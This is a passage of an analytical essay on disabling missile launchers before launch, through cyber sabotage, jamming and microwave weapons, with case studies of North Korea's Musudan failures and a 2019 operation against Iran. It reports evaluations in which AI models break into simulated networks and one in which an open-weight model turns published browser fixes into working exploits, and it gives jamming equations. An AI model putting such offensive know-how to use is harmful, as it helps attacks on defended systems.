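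Failure at any of these steps ruins the attack, so the chances multiply. Let *K* be the chance that the attacker's knowledge is good enough, *A* the chance of getting access, *F* the chance of finding a usable flaw and *E* the chance that the effect is reliable, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the whole attack works is then

*P* = *K* × *A* × *F* × *E*

If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, *P* is about 41 percent. If the chance of gaining access is only 20 percent and the rest stay at 80, *P* falls to about 10 percent. Nobody outside the secret programmes knows the real figures, but an attacker who is excellent at three steps and poor at one will usually fail.

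Even a successful attack may disable only some of a state's launchers. Suppose a state has 60 launchers, 40 of them run the vulnerable program, and the attacker's code has reached 30 of those 40. If the code works on 90% of the launchers it has reached, it disables 27 and leaves 33 able to fire.

The attacker also needs a way to tell whether the attack worked. A drone can photograph the damage to a bombed launcher, but a launcher with a corrupted computer looks the same as a healthy one. If it doesn't fire, its crew may just have no orders. Intercepted messages about repairs might show that the attack worked. Without such evidence, a prudent commander will keep treating every launcher as dangerous, and the cyber attack will save few bombs or interceptors.

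An attacker who gains access early may also lose it before the war. If an update, repair or inspection has a 5 percent chance each month of removing the attacker's code, the code has only a 29 percent chance of lasting two years. Waiting reduces this risk, but the attacker may then be unable to get in at all.

### Routes and effects

In *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, a 2019 commentary for the British institute Chatham House, Patricia Lewis and Beyza Unal write that an attacker could interfere with a missile by exploiting its design, altering its hardware or software, or opening a hidden path into its command system. The table compares the three routes such interference could take to reach a launcher.

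| Route | When the work must begin | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Years ahead, before the part leaves the factory | Reaches machines that never touch a network | The attacker can't choose which missile gets the part, or easily control when it fails |
| Maintenance | Months or years ahead | The owner's own staff carry data to isolated machines | Depends on the habits of particular people, and the next service may undo it |
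| Connected networks | Weeks to years ahead | The attacker can change the code and choose the moment | The launcher may have no connection, or its owner may cut it in a crisis |

Isolating a launcher from outside networks protects it less than it seems to. Lewis and Unal point out that people often accidentally connect isolated systems by plugging in a phone, laptop or external drive. Malicious code may then lie inactive for months or years until a set time or event triggers it. But if the attacker cannot contact the code after delivery, it must already contain all its instructions, and the attacker cannot correct it if the owner changes the system.

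The mildest effect is delay, which is a form of suppression. A fault in the maintenance records that keeps a unit in garrison for a day, or a launch computer that has to restart, gives the attacker time for aircraft to arrive. Wrong data can be harder to notice. A missile with a false position or target may launch normally and miss, although a missile that misses a military base may hit a town. Complete failure, in which the missile will not fire or destroys itself, is the most useful effect in war but also the most likely to start an investigation.

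According to Lewis and Unal, a country whose missile fails may never know whether the cause was a design flaw, a common malfunction or a cyber attack. Even an investigation may not identify the cause. This uncertainty helps an attacker keep a cyber weapon secret. The weapon may also frighten its target without ever having worked, because a state that suspects sabotage may distrust working missiles.

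Sabotaging a missile development programme is much easier than disarming a force in wartime. A programme runs for years and uses a few test sites, and each spoiled test delays it, so an attacker can fail often and still slow it down. In a war, the attacker must affect many launchers within hours. Stuxnet, the best-known successful sabotage by software, was more like an attack on a development programme. The United States and Israel reportedly used it against Iran's uranium enrichment. Its target was a fixed plant that the attackers could strike repeatedly, and it worked for several years until the Iranians discovered it and recovered.

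### What AI had changed by 2026

Finding flaws in software used to require scarce experts, but AI now does much of that work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

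AISI also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model can sustain a long attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to fully controlling it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

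Progress has been fast even for AI. AISI measures it by how long a human would need to do the tasks that the best models complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the revised trend.

Criminals and spies have taken up the same tools. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that researchers have found AI identifying security flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of real intrusions. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish each security fix before users receive it. GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases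 of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, so its maker cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skill, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability, between two closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Epoch warns that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

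AISI used a different method and got a similar figure. In July 2026 it found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

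The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out in November 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. With a lag this short, North Korea or Iran can have roughly the skill of the best American models within months of their release.

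### Isolated, old and undocumented hardware

These results apply best to targets that resemble the tests. AISI gave Mythos Preview network access at the start of a simulation that had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. A missile programme has many such networks, at parts makers, design offices and transport firms. AI could therefore help an attacker steal drawings and software and so learn more about a launcher, even if no model ever connects to one.

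A launcher lacks almost everything that made the Firefox experiment easy. Firefox's source code is public, each published fix points to the mistake it corrects, and researchers can try an attack on as many copies as they need. A launcher's software and its fixes are secret, and the only copies may be inside guarded vehicles. AI reduces part of this difficulty because a model can analyse a finished program without its source code, a skill included in AISI's exercises, but someone must still obtain the program.

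Sometimes an attacker can obtain a whole launcher. North Korea, for example, sold Scud missiles to Egypt, Libya, Pakistan, Syria, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, and any of these buyers could let a foreign intelligence service examine one. The service might not learn much that applies to newer North Korean missiles. An old launcher can be easier to attack if it runs unpatched software, but the service might find very little software to attack in an early Scud, which steers with gyroscopes and simple electronics.

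A newer version of Mythos Preview became the first AI model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The earlier version's failure had made control of machinery seem to be a weakness of AI models. But that version got stuck in the ordinary office computers that led to the machinery, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could control the machinery itself. Launchers therefore can't be assumed safe just because they are machines and not office computers.

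But three successes in ten attempts are less reassuring for an attacker in a war than in a laboratory. A laboratory can reset its network after each failure, and if each attempt has a 30 percent chance, ten attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. A real launch crew may notice the first failed attempt and disconnect the computer, which leaves the attacker with only one try. Ten trials give a poor estimate of the chance that a single try works, because three successes are statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

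Rehearsal could raise that rate, but it requires a faithful copy of the launcher. Copying only the software isn't enough, because its effect depends on the wiring, the sensors, the missile and the crew's procedures. A replica won't include local modifications that nobody has documented. An AI model can suggest what the missing parts probably do, and it may often be right, but the attacker learns which guesses were wrong only when the attack fails.

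Suppose that, in the formula above, access has a 20 percent chance of success and each of the other steps has an 80 percent chance. If AI makes finding a flaw certain, *P* rises from about 10 to 13 percent. This gain is largest for an attacker who already has good spies. If AI also doubles the chance of access, by breaking into suppliers' networks, *P* reaches about 26 percent.

### Official audits and the defender's use of AI

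The fullest public evidence about the security of weapons concerns American ones. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that Pentagon testers routinely found flaws serious enough to threaten a weapon's mission and had taken control of systems with relatively simple tools. Programme officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

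The auditors drew on nearly 30 years of published research and on recent tests, and they covered all the armed services and systems in space. Many of the problems were basic, such as poor password management, and the testers often went undetected. The Pentagon had largely ignored a series of earlier warnings, as The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) recounts.

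A later GAO review credited the Pentagon with progress but found contracts whose cybersecurity requirements were unclear or missing (Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*). A manufacturer has little reason to supply security that the buyer has not ordered. In June 2025 the GAO still listed weak cybersecurity practices among the Pentagon's unresolved problems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A year later, the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the office that oversees weapon testing with more work than it could handle and too little expertise for some programmes.

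These audits make it plausible that other countries' missiles also have serious flaws, since the richest military in the world did not keep them out of its own weapons. They are much weaker evidence that an enemy could reach those flaws, because the testers had official permission and the American weapons they tested were unusually dependent on software and networks. A North Korean launcher may be harder to attack even if its software is worse.

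AI gives the owner of a launcher an advantage over an attacker, because the owner has the source code, the drawings and the vehicle, and can repeat a test a thousand times without alerting anyone. With an open-weight model, the owner can also search secret code for flaws on an isolated computer, without sending it to a foreign company. Open-weight models match the best closed models about half a year later, so even a state that American firms refuse to serve can do this after that delay.

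After finding a flaw, engineers must write a correction, check that it doesn't disturb the launch sequence, and install it on every vehicle. This may take months for a force that keeps some launchers on alert, and a careless update could disable them all. An attacker who obtains one corrected copy can compare it with the old version, much as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox, and attack launchers that haven't been updated. AI probably helps defenders who update quickly and hurts those who can't, which may include many missile forces.

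### The reported sabotage of North Korea's missiles

The New York Times reported in March 2017 that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme. The strikes were meant to make test launches fail in their opening seconds. According to the report, which the Anchorage Daily News carried as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), President George W. Bush had earlier expanded an effort to plant defects in parts on their way to North Korea. Lewis and Unal mention a separate claim that American hacking caused a failed test in 2012.

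The reporters had fairly good evidence that an American effort existed. They had interviewed officials from two administrations and found military documents that praised pre-launch attack, some of which pointed to North Korea as an urgent target. Their evidence that the effort had worked was much weaker. They noted that many missiles began to fail after the order, but relied mainly on the Musudan missile's overall failure rate of 88 percent. The newspaper agreed with officials to withhold details of the methods, so readers could not link any particular method to a particular failure.

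The report was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It included the views of experts who blamed manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence, and noted that three medium-range missiles had flown successfully in the previous eight months. It also concluded that the United States still could not effectively counter North Korea's missile programme. The newspaper had begun its inquiry in spring 2016, as the failures mounted, so other evidence is needed to confirm the suspicion those failures raised.

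The Musudan is an intermediate-range missile fired from a mobile launcher. North Korea probably never flew it before 2016. The table lists that year's tests, based on press reports and analysis from 38 North, an American website on North Korea.

| Date in 2016 | Outcome | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Failure | Missile type unconfirmed |
| 28 April | Failure | Possibly two missiles |
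| Late May | Failure at launch | Missile type unconfirmed |
| 21 June | Broke up about 150 km away | Whether to count it as a partial success |
| 21 June | Rose above 1,000 km and landed 400 km away | Whether the warhead would survive a normal flight |
| 15 October | Exploded soon after launch | Missile type disputed |
| 20 October | Exploded and scorched its launcher | Missile type disputed |

If two missiles failed on 28 April, there were eight launches and seven failures, which matches the 88 percent. The seven include the June missile that broke up, which 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016) called a clear failure. But in October, 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016) counted the June pair as one success and one partial success, which lowers the failure rate to 75 percent.

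The October tests may not have involved the Musudan. Yonhap's *N. Korea's failed missile tests could have involved KN-08* (2016) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in nuclear proliferation, had studied satellite images of the launch site and suggested that both missiles could have been KN-08s, a type of ICBM. The American and South Korean militaries had identified them as Musudans. Their identification is some evidence but isn't decisive, because US Strategic Command had mistaken a test of an extended-range Scud for three Nodongs the month before. Without the October launches, the Musudan's failure rate is 83 percent, or 67 percent if the June break-up counts as a partial success.

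### Why the missiles may have failed without sabotage

The Musudan was an altered copy of the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s. North Korean engineers had lengthened its fuel tanks by two or three metres to increase its range. 38 North's *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016) describes a computer simulation which suggested that the Musudan in fact had a shorter range than the R-27 for any given payload. The longer body had probably also made it less stable and less reliable.

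The engineers seem to have noticed the instability. The missile that flew well in June had eight grid fins around its base, which do not appear in earlier photographs of the Musudan. Fins steady a missile in early flight, so the improvement suggests that bad aerodynamics caused some of the earlier failures. Aerodynamics can't explain all of them, since fins make no difference to a missile that explodes on the launcher.

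Old or badly copied parts are another likely cause. Any surplus Soviet hardware was at least 40 years old by 2016, according to 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016), which also describes first-hand how rocket engines failed simply because production moved from England to Ireland. Other countries have struggled to copy Soviet missiles even with more help. China needed over five years to fly its versions of two Soviet designs, despite having the documents and Soviet scientists. According to the Arms Control Association's *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?*, Iraq largely failed to copy the engine of an air-defence missile although it had 50 to 100 examples to measure.

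North Korea also tested the Musudan too quickly to learn much from each failure. Finding and correcting a fault in a rocket takes at least several months, but the second attempt came less than two weeks after the first. Launching two missiles together, as may have happened on 28 April, wastes the second if both have the same fault. The Lowy Institute's *North Korea's missile tests keep failing, and the reason is politics* (2016) attributes the haste to political pressure, and 38 North suggested that Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, was impatient for a success.

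Some of these explanations are still compatible with sabotage. ROK Drop's *Musudan Launcher Damaged In Failed Missile Test* quotes a Yonhap report in which South Korean officials blamed the 20 October explosion on defective fuel pipes. A North Korean factory may have made the pipes badly, or a foreign agency may have tampered with them. The Washington Times (2017) noted that North Korea was still buying parts from abroad, including from China and Russia, and that someone could have intercepted and doctored them. Only examining the pipes or their supplier's records could show which happened.

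### What the failure count can and cannot settle

A high failure rate is evidence of sabotage only if it is much higher than the rate without sabotage, and nobody knows that rate for the Musudan. As an illustration, if sabotage made 90 percent of launches fail, the chance of exactly seven failures in eight would be 8 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1, or about 38 percent. The table compares this with the chance of the same result at different natural failure rates.

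| Assumed failure rate without sabotage | Chance of exactly seven failures in eight | How many times likelier the result is with sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.008 percent | About 4,700 |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 12 |
| 70 percent | 20 percent | 2 |
| 83 percent | 37 percent | About 1 |

For a mature missile that normally fails one time in five, the Musudan's record would be overwhelming evidence that something unusual had happened. For a new missile that normally fails 70 percent of the time, the same record would raise the probability of sabotage only from one in two to about two in three, and if the normal failure rate were 83 percent, it would not change the probability at all.

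38 North compares the Musudan with Vanguard, the satellite rocket that the United States tested under intense political pressure in the late 1950s. Six Vanguard launches at roughly monthly intervals produced one success, a failure rate of 83 percent. Vanguard shows that hurried testing alone can produce a record this bad, though one programme cannot establish how often the Musudan would have failed without sabotage.

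The calculation also treats each launch as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If one uncorrected fault destroyed the first four missiles, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

North Korea's earlier record is not a clear baseline either. The New York Times cited a 2001 analysis by the missile expert Timothy McCarthy, who found that the country had avoided the usual failures to a degree that appeared "completely unique in the history of missile development". Compared with that record, the later failures look suspicious. But the early missiles were close copies of Soviet designs and had few test flights. 38 North also lists the first flights of the Nodong, both Taepodong rockets, the Unha and the KN-11 submarine missile as failures, and the Nodong and the first Taepodong flew long before 2014.

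Jeffrey Lewis's *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (2017) argues that North Korea's launch failures came from developing many new designs at once, and that many of the new missiles, especially the solid-fuel ones, were working well. The KN-11's record supports this. The missile failed at least twice in 2016, in April and July, and then flew about 310 miles in August. That flight is hard to reconcile with an American ability to stop North Korean launches at will.

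Sabotage would still fit the record if the defects were in parts that only the Musudan used, since other missiles would then fly normally. But a theory of selective sabotage can fit almost any record, because each success can be explained as a missile that the saboteurs missed or chose to spare. To be testable, the theory would have to predict which missiles will fail.

North Korea's progress in 2017 counts against any claim that sabotage had crippled its missile programme. In May it successfully flew the Hwasong-12, which used a different engine from the Musudan's, and in July it launched its first ICBM twice. The ICBM flew, although Schilling (2017) tempers the early praise for it in *North Korea's ICBM Test Wasn't as Successful as We Thought*. A year earlier, 38 North had not expected that the ICBMs known at the time would be operational before 2020.

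Advocates of the American effort said it had delayed the programme by several years. That could still be true, since nobody can observe how fast North Korea would have advanced if left alone. The change of engine does not show whether the effort worked either. Engineers might abandon an engine because an enemy had corrupted its supply of parts, or because it was poorly suited to a mobile missile.

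Much better evidence could exist in secret. North Korea may have kept debris and flight data, and American agencies may have records that match a particular action to a particular failure. Kim reportedly ordered an investigation into sabotage in autumn 2016, which suggests he took the possibility seriously but doesn't mean he found anything. On the public evidence, an American attempt at sabotage is probable, some effect is possible, and ordinary engineering trouble is enough to explain most of the failures.

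### The 2019 operation against Iran

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved and then called off an airstrike in response. Two days later, anonymous officials told the Associated Press that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had instead disabled computers that controlled Iranian rocket and missile launchers. The computers belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The attack had been planned over several weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019).

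If true, this would be the clearest known case of a left-of-launch cyber attack on a deployed force. But news organisations disagreed about what had happened. Kannan (2019), in *What Really Happened in the Cyber Command Action Against Iran?*, compared their accounts and concluded there had probably been three operations: one against missile launch controls, one against an intelligence group that tracked oil tankers, and one against the communications of an Iranian-backed militia. Some sources called the operations very effective but did not make clear which ones they meant.

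The attackers would have had trouble judging the effect on missiles. Kannan cites a New York Times report that the only way to know would be for Iran to try to fire a missile and fail. Iran's telecommunications minister said that no American attack had succeeded. A cybersecurity expert pointed out in SecurityWeek's *US Cyber Attack on Iran Shrouded in Digital ‘Fog of War’* that only the Iranians could tell whether a military target was damaged, and that they had every reason not to admit it.

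In late August, senior American officials gave The New York Times a different account. They said that the operation had wiped out a database the Revolutionary Guard used to choose which tankers to attack, and that reports of an attack on missile systems were "inaccurate". Chesney (2019), in *A Cyber Command Operational Update*, takes this as a warning that outsiders should be careful about believing such stories. The same caution applies to the denial, since officials might deny a real attack to protect a method they hoped to use again. Still, the later account is more specific, and it came from senior officials. CFR's *Attack on Iranian computer systems* (2019), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' database of cyber operations, still lists missile launch systems as the target.

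The officials disclosed the database attack partly to answer colleagues who thought it had sacrificed too much intelligence. Destroying data on an enemy's network may reveal the intrusion and end any intelligence collection there. Chesney cautions that the attacker may not lose all access, because a capable agency probably keeps several ways in. The officials also said they were surprised by how long the damage had lasted. That is encouraging for cyber attack in general, but a database of ships is a much easier target than a launcher because the database has to be on a network to be useful.

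In January 2020 Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. If the June 2019 operation reached any launch computers, Iran had repaired them by then or had enough others.

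## Jamming and other electronic attacks on launch units

An electronic attacker has an easier way into a launcher than a cyber attacker, who has to get software or data into its computer. A radio receiver picks up any energy on its frequency, whoever sends it, so the electronic attacker doesn't need a copy of the launcher's software or an accomplice among its suppliers. But jamming usually stops working when the jammer leaves or is switched off, and it affects only receivers that are in use.

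### What an electronic attack could affect

*Electromagnetic Attack*, a US Air Force Academy lesson for cadets, divides such attacks into jamming, deception and directed energy. Jamming drowns a signal in noise. Deception sends a false signal that the receiver mistakes for a real one. Directed energy damages the electronics. The form most relevant to launchers is the high-power microwave weapon, which emits short, intense pulses of radio energy.

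| Target | Jamming or deception | Microwave pulse | How the unit might carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio that receives orders | The crew misses an order | Damage through the antenna | Cable, courier or orders received earlier |
| Satellite navigation | The receiver loses its position or computes a wrong one | Damage through the antenna | Surveyed firing site and inertial guidance |
| Radars protecting the unit | Operators miss approaching aircraft or see false ones | Damage through the antenna | Hiding, or other radars |
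| Launch computers and missile electronics | Little effect | Restart, wrong reading or lasting damage | Shielding and spare equipment |

An attacker can create a false track on a radar by recording its signal and sending back an altered copy. It is much harder to deceive a launch crew with a false order if orders need valid authentication codes.

A ballistic missile launcher needs no radar to hit a fixed target, because the crew enters the coordinates beforehand. Jamming the radars that the surrounding air defences need to hit aircraft may not delay a launch, but it can let bombers get close enough to attack the launcher.

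Jamming helps an approaching aircraft most at long range. A radar's echo travels out and back and weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while noise from a jammer on the aircraft travels one way and weakens with the square. Halving the distance therefore cuts the jammer's advantage to a quarter. When the aircraft is close enough, the radar detects it through the noise, which engineers call burn-through.

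### The jamming equation

GlobalSpec's textbook extract *EW 102* stresses that a jammer affects the receiver, not the transmitter. The jamming therefore has to reach the launcher to block an order from headquarters, and has to reach headquarters as well to block the crew's reply.

Engineers compare the strength of the jamming with that of the wanted signal at the receiver. For a one-way radio link, the jamming-to-signal ratio is

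J/S = (Pj × Gj × Rs²) / (Ps × Gs × Rj²)

- *J* and *S* are the power that the receiver gets from the jammer and from the sender.
- *Pj* and *Ps* are the power that the jammer and the sender transmit.
- *Gj* and *Gs* are the gains of their antennas, meaning how strongly each concentrates its energy towards the receiver.
- *Rj* and *Rs* are their distances from the receiver.

Suppose a 10-watt transmitter is 10 km from a launcher's receiver, a 1,000-watt jammer is 100 km away, and their antenna gains are equal. Then

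J/S = (1,000 × 10²) / (10 × 100²) = 1

The jammer is a hundred times as powerful but ten times as far away, so the two signals arrive at equal strength. Whether that breaks the link depends on the receiver. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), in the electronic warfare journal JED, treats jamming as effective against ordinary radios in some situations when it is about twice as strong as the signal. According to the Air Force Academy lesson, a modern radar can keep a usable track when the jamming is about ten times as strong as the echo. A radio that sends a short message slowly, with error-correcting codes, can also tolerate jamming stronger than its signal.

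The simple equation assumes that both signals have a clear path and share one channel, and that the receiver's antenna is equally sensitive in both directions. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | J/S |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The sender moves from 10 km to 5 km away | 0.25 |
| The receiver's antenna is 100 times as sensitive towards the sender as towards the jammer | 0.01 |
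| The radio hops among 100 channels and the jammer covers them all | 0.01 |
| A hill blocks the jammer but not the sender | Near 0 |
| The sender and the jammer are both near the ground | 0.01 |
| The sender is near the ground and the jammer is on an aircraft in clear view | 100 |

### Distance, terrain, antennas and hopping

Most of these changes favour the defender, who chooses where to put the radios and what kind to buy. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* gives a fuller version of the equation that includes the receiving antenna's gain towards the jammer and towards the sender. With the directional antenna in the table, the jammer would need 100,000 watts, or have to fly to within 10 km, to restore equal strength. The advantage disappears if the jammer lies in the same direction as the sender.

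JED gives an example of how much small movements matter. Two radios are 3 km apart, and a jammer 4 km from one of them overpowers the other's signal. The radios would have to move to within about 2.5 km of each other for the signal to match the jamming. If the jammer backs away to 5 km, the signal matches the jamming at 3.1 km, so the link works again even though neither radio has moved. JED warns that the jammer's operators may still tell their commander that they have cut the link.

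The last two rows of the table follow from how radio waves behave near the ground, where reflections make a signal weaken with roughly the fourth power of distance. According to JED, this effect starts at about 1 km for low antennas and common military frequencies. It weakens the signal of a distant jammer on the ground more than that of a nearby sender. It has little effect on a jammer on an aircraft but still weakens the signal of the sender on the ground, which is why the aircraft's ratio is 100. An aircraft at 10,000 metres also has a radio horizon of about 400 km, against about 13 km for a jammer on a 10-metre mast. Air forces therefore put powerful jammers on aircraft, and defenders try to keep those aircraft away or put a mountain between them and the launcher.

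A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second in an order known only to the sender and the receiver. A jammer can concentrate its power on one channel and miss most of the message, or spread it over all the channels, which weakens the jamming on each. It can also try to detect each hop and follow it, but radio waves take time to travel. In the example, the jammer is at least 90 km from the sender and 100 km from the receiver, so its response arrives at least 0.6 milliseconds after the signal, which is too late if the radio changes channel faster than that.

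The sender can also repeat a launch order. If jamming has a 90 percent chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 88 percent. Repeating the order under identical conditions would help much less, so a prudent sender varies the time, frequency and route.

Satellite navigation is far easier to jam, because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. If a satellite and a jammer had the same power and antenna gain, the signal from a jammer 100 km from the receiver would arrive 40,000 times as strong as the satellite's. Military receivers use coded signals and special antennas to reject much of the jamming.

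### Microwave weapons

A microwave weapon disrupts or damages circuits directly, so unlike a jammer, it doesn't have to compete with a signal. Its pulse enters through antennas, cables or gaps in a metal casing and creates currents that the circuits cannot handle. A weak pulse may make a computer restart, which delays a launch, while a strong one may burn out a component. The pulse's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so at 1 km it is a hundredth of what it was at 100 metres.

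The United States' best-known design is CHAMP, a microwave device that the Air Force fitted into a cruise missile launched from a B-52 bomber. According to DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, the missile could fly 700 miles at low altitude and emit pulses near its targets. David Deptula, a retired general who had run the air wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, believed such a weapon could disable a North Korean ballistic missile on its launch pad. The National Interest's *CHAMP* adds that the weapon would have to fly very close to the ballistic missiles.

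A cruise missile that can get close enough to hit a launcher with a microwave pulse could carry explosives instead, which would be more likely to work. The pulse might affect several launchers parked together and kill nobody, but, as with a cyber attack, the attacker could not easily tell whether it had worked.

Popular Science's *The military is testing a weapon that aims to destroy electronics* reported that the Air Force and Navy developed a successor to CHAMP called HiJENKS and tested it for two months in the California desert in 2022. Asia Times (2022) relays the journalist Kelsey Atherton's cautions that North Korea keeps its nuclear weapons in shelters hardened against electronic attack and that a microwave beam is unlikely to stop a ballistic missile in flight. The weapon would therefore have to arrive after the crew brought the missile out of its shelter and before launch. No published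 test shows either CHAMP or HiJENKS stopping a missile launcher.

The electricity for each shot is only part of the cost of a microwave weapon. In *The Enduring Role of Fires on the Modern Battlefield*, Tom Karako, who runs missile defence research at CSIS, also counts the cost of building, maintaining and operating these weapons throughout their lives. He still thinks investment in microwave weapons and jammers will be pivotal for missile defence, but he thinks it is too early to predict that they will replace missiles and shells.

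### Cognitive electronic warfare

Traditional jamming systems compare an incoming signal with a library of known signals, find the closest match and apply the response that specialists prepared for it. This works badly when the signal is new. Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines* describes "war reserve" modes, which armed forces keep off the air in peacetime so that nobody can record them. The library is therefore most likely to fail at the start of a war.

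Cognitive electronic warfare replaces the fixed library with software that adapts. In *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026), Karen Haigh, an engineer and co-author of a textbook on the subject, describes this software as running in a loop. It classifies a signal, or recognises it as unfamiliar, then predicts how well each available response would work and chooses one. It compares the expected effect with the observed one and uses the difference to improve its next choice. By her definition, a system that only classifies signals with a trained network, and never changes after delivery, is not fully cognitive.

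Learning during a mission is difficult because there may be very few examples. A single radio can have more than a thousand adjustable parameters, and a rare signal may prove lethal before the software receives a second example of it. Haigh says that deep neural networks cannot learn from a single example in the field. She proposes training a large network beforehand to extract useful features, freezing most of it, and letting a small, fast program on top learn during the mission. Knowledge of physics also helps because it rules out many explanations before any data arrive. All of this must run on the aircraft's own computer, often without a connection to a larger one.

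The loop also needs feedback, which a launch unit may not provide. A jammed radar often changes frequency or mode, which the software can use as evidence that its jamming had some effect. A launcher that is only receiving transmits nothing, so the jammer cannot detect whether an order arrived. Cognitive methods should therefore work better against the radars protecting launchers, and against radios that reply, than against a silent receiver.

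Defenders can use the same methods, and they get better feedback because a radar or radio can measure directly how well it is receiving, while the jammer usually has to guess. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) describes a radar that scores its last waveform and uses the score to choose the next. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) treats the choice of frequency as a series of such decisions, and criticises some earlier work for assuming unrealistic knowledge of the jammer.

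### From DARPA's experiments to Angry Kitten

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began working on this problem well before the current wave of AI. Its communications programme, *BLADE*, aimed to detect new radio threats, devise countermeasures in the field and judge the damage from observable changes in the transmissions. After flight tests in 2016, the contractor Lockheed Martin said the system countered new threats "in minutes, not months", according to RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). The quote covers only speed, and a planner would also want to know how often the countermeasures worked.

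A parallel programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, had the same aim for unknown radars. In *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016), the contractor, BAE Systems, reported success against advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, where simulated radars could react to the jamming. Its contract was by then worth $35.5 million.

Ordinary practice remained much slower. In the RAND study *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) concluded that Air Force systems would have to adapt within seconds to minutes to counter the most advanced threats, and that the existing update process was not designed to work that fast. The Air Force unit responsible for updates had set itself a goal of three hours (Breaking Defense, *180 minutes to kill*, 2023). Its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, later told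 C4ISRNET that more than half of the 70 systems it handled had reached that goal. This is one of the few published measurements in the field, but it covers only how soon an update is ready, not how well the countermeasure works.

The best-documented recent system is a jamming pod called Angry Kitten. Engineers first built it to imitate enemy jammers in training, and it worked well enough that the Air Force adopted it as a weapon. *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that F-16 fighters first used it in combat during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. In a separate exercise, the crew of a rescue aircraft received new jamming techniques by satellite between flights. Developing and distributing such techniques had previously taken several days.

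People still did much of the adapting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* describes earlier tests on C-130 aircraft, in which engineers flew with the pod and changed its techniques during the mission. They relied on reports from the test range about how the simulated threats responded, which an enemy would not supply. Trevithick calls a system that adapts by itself mid-mission the "holy grail" of the field, which implies that nobody has publicly shown one ready for combat.

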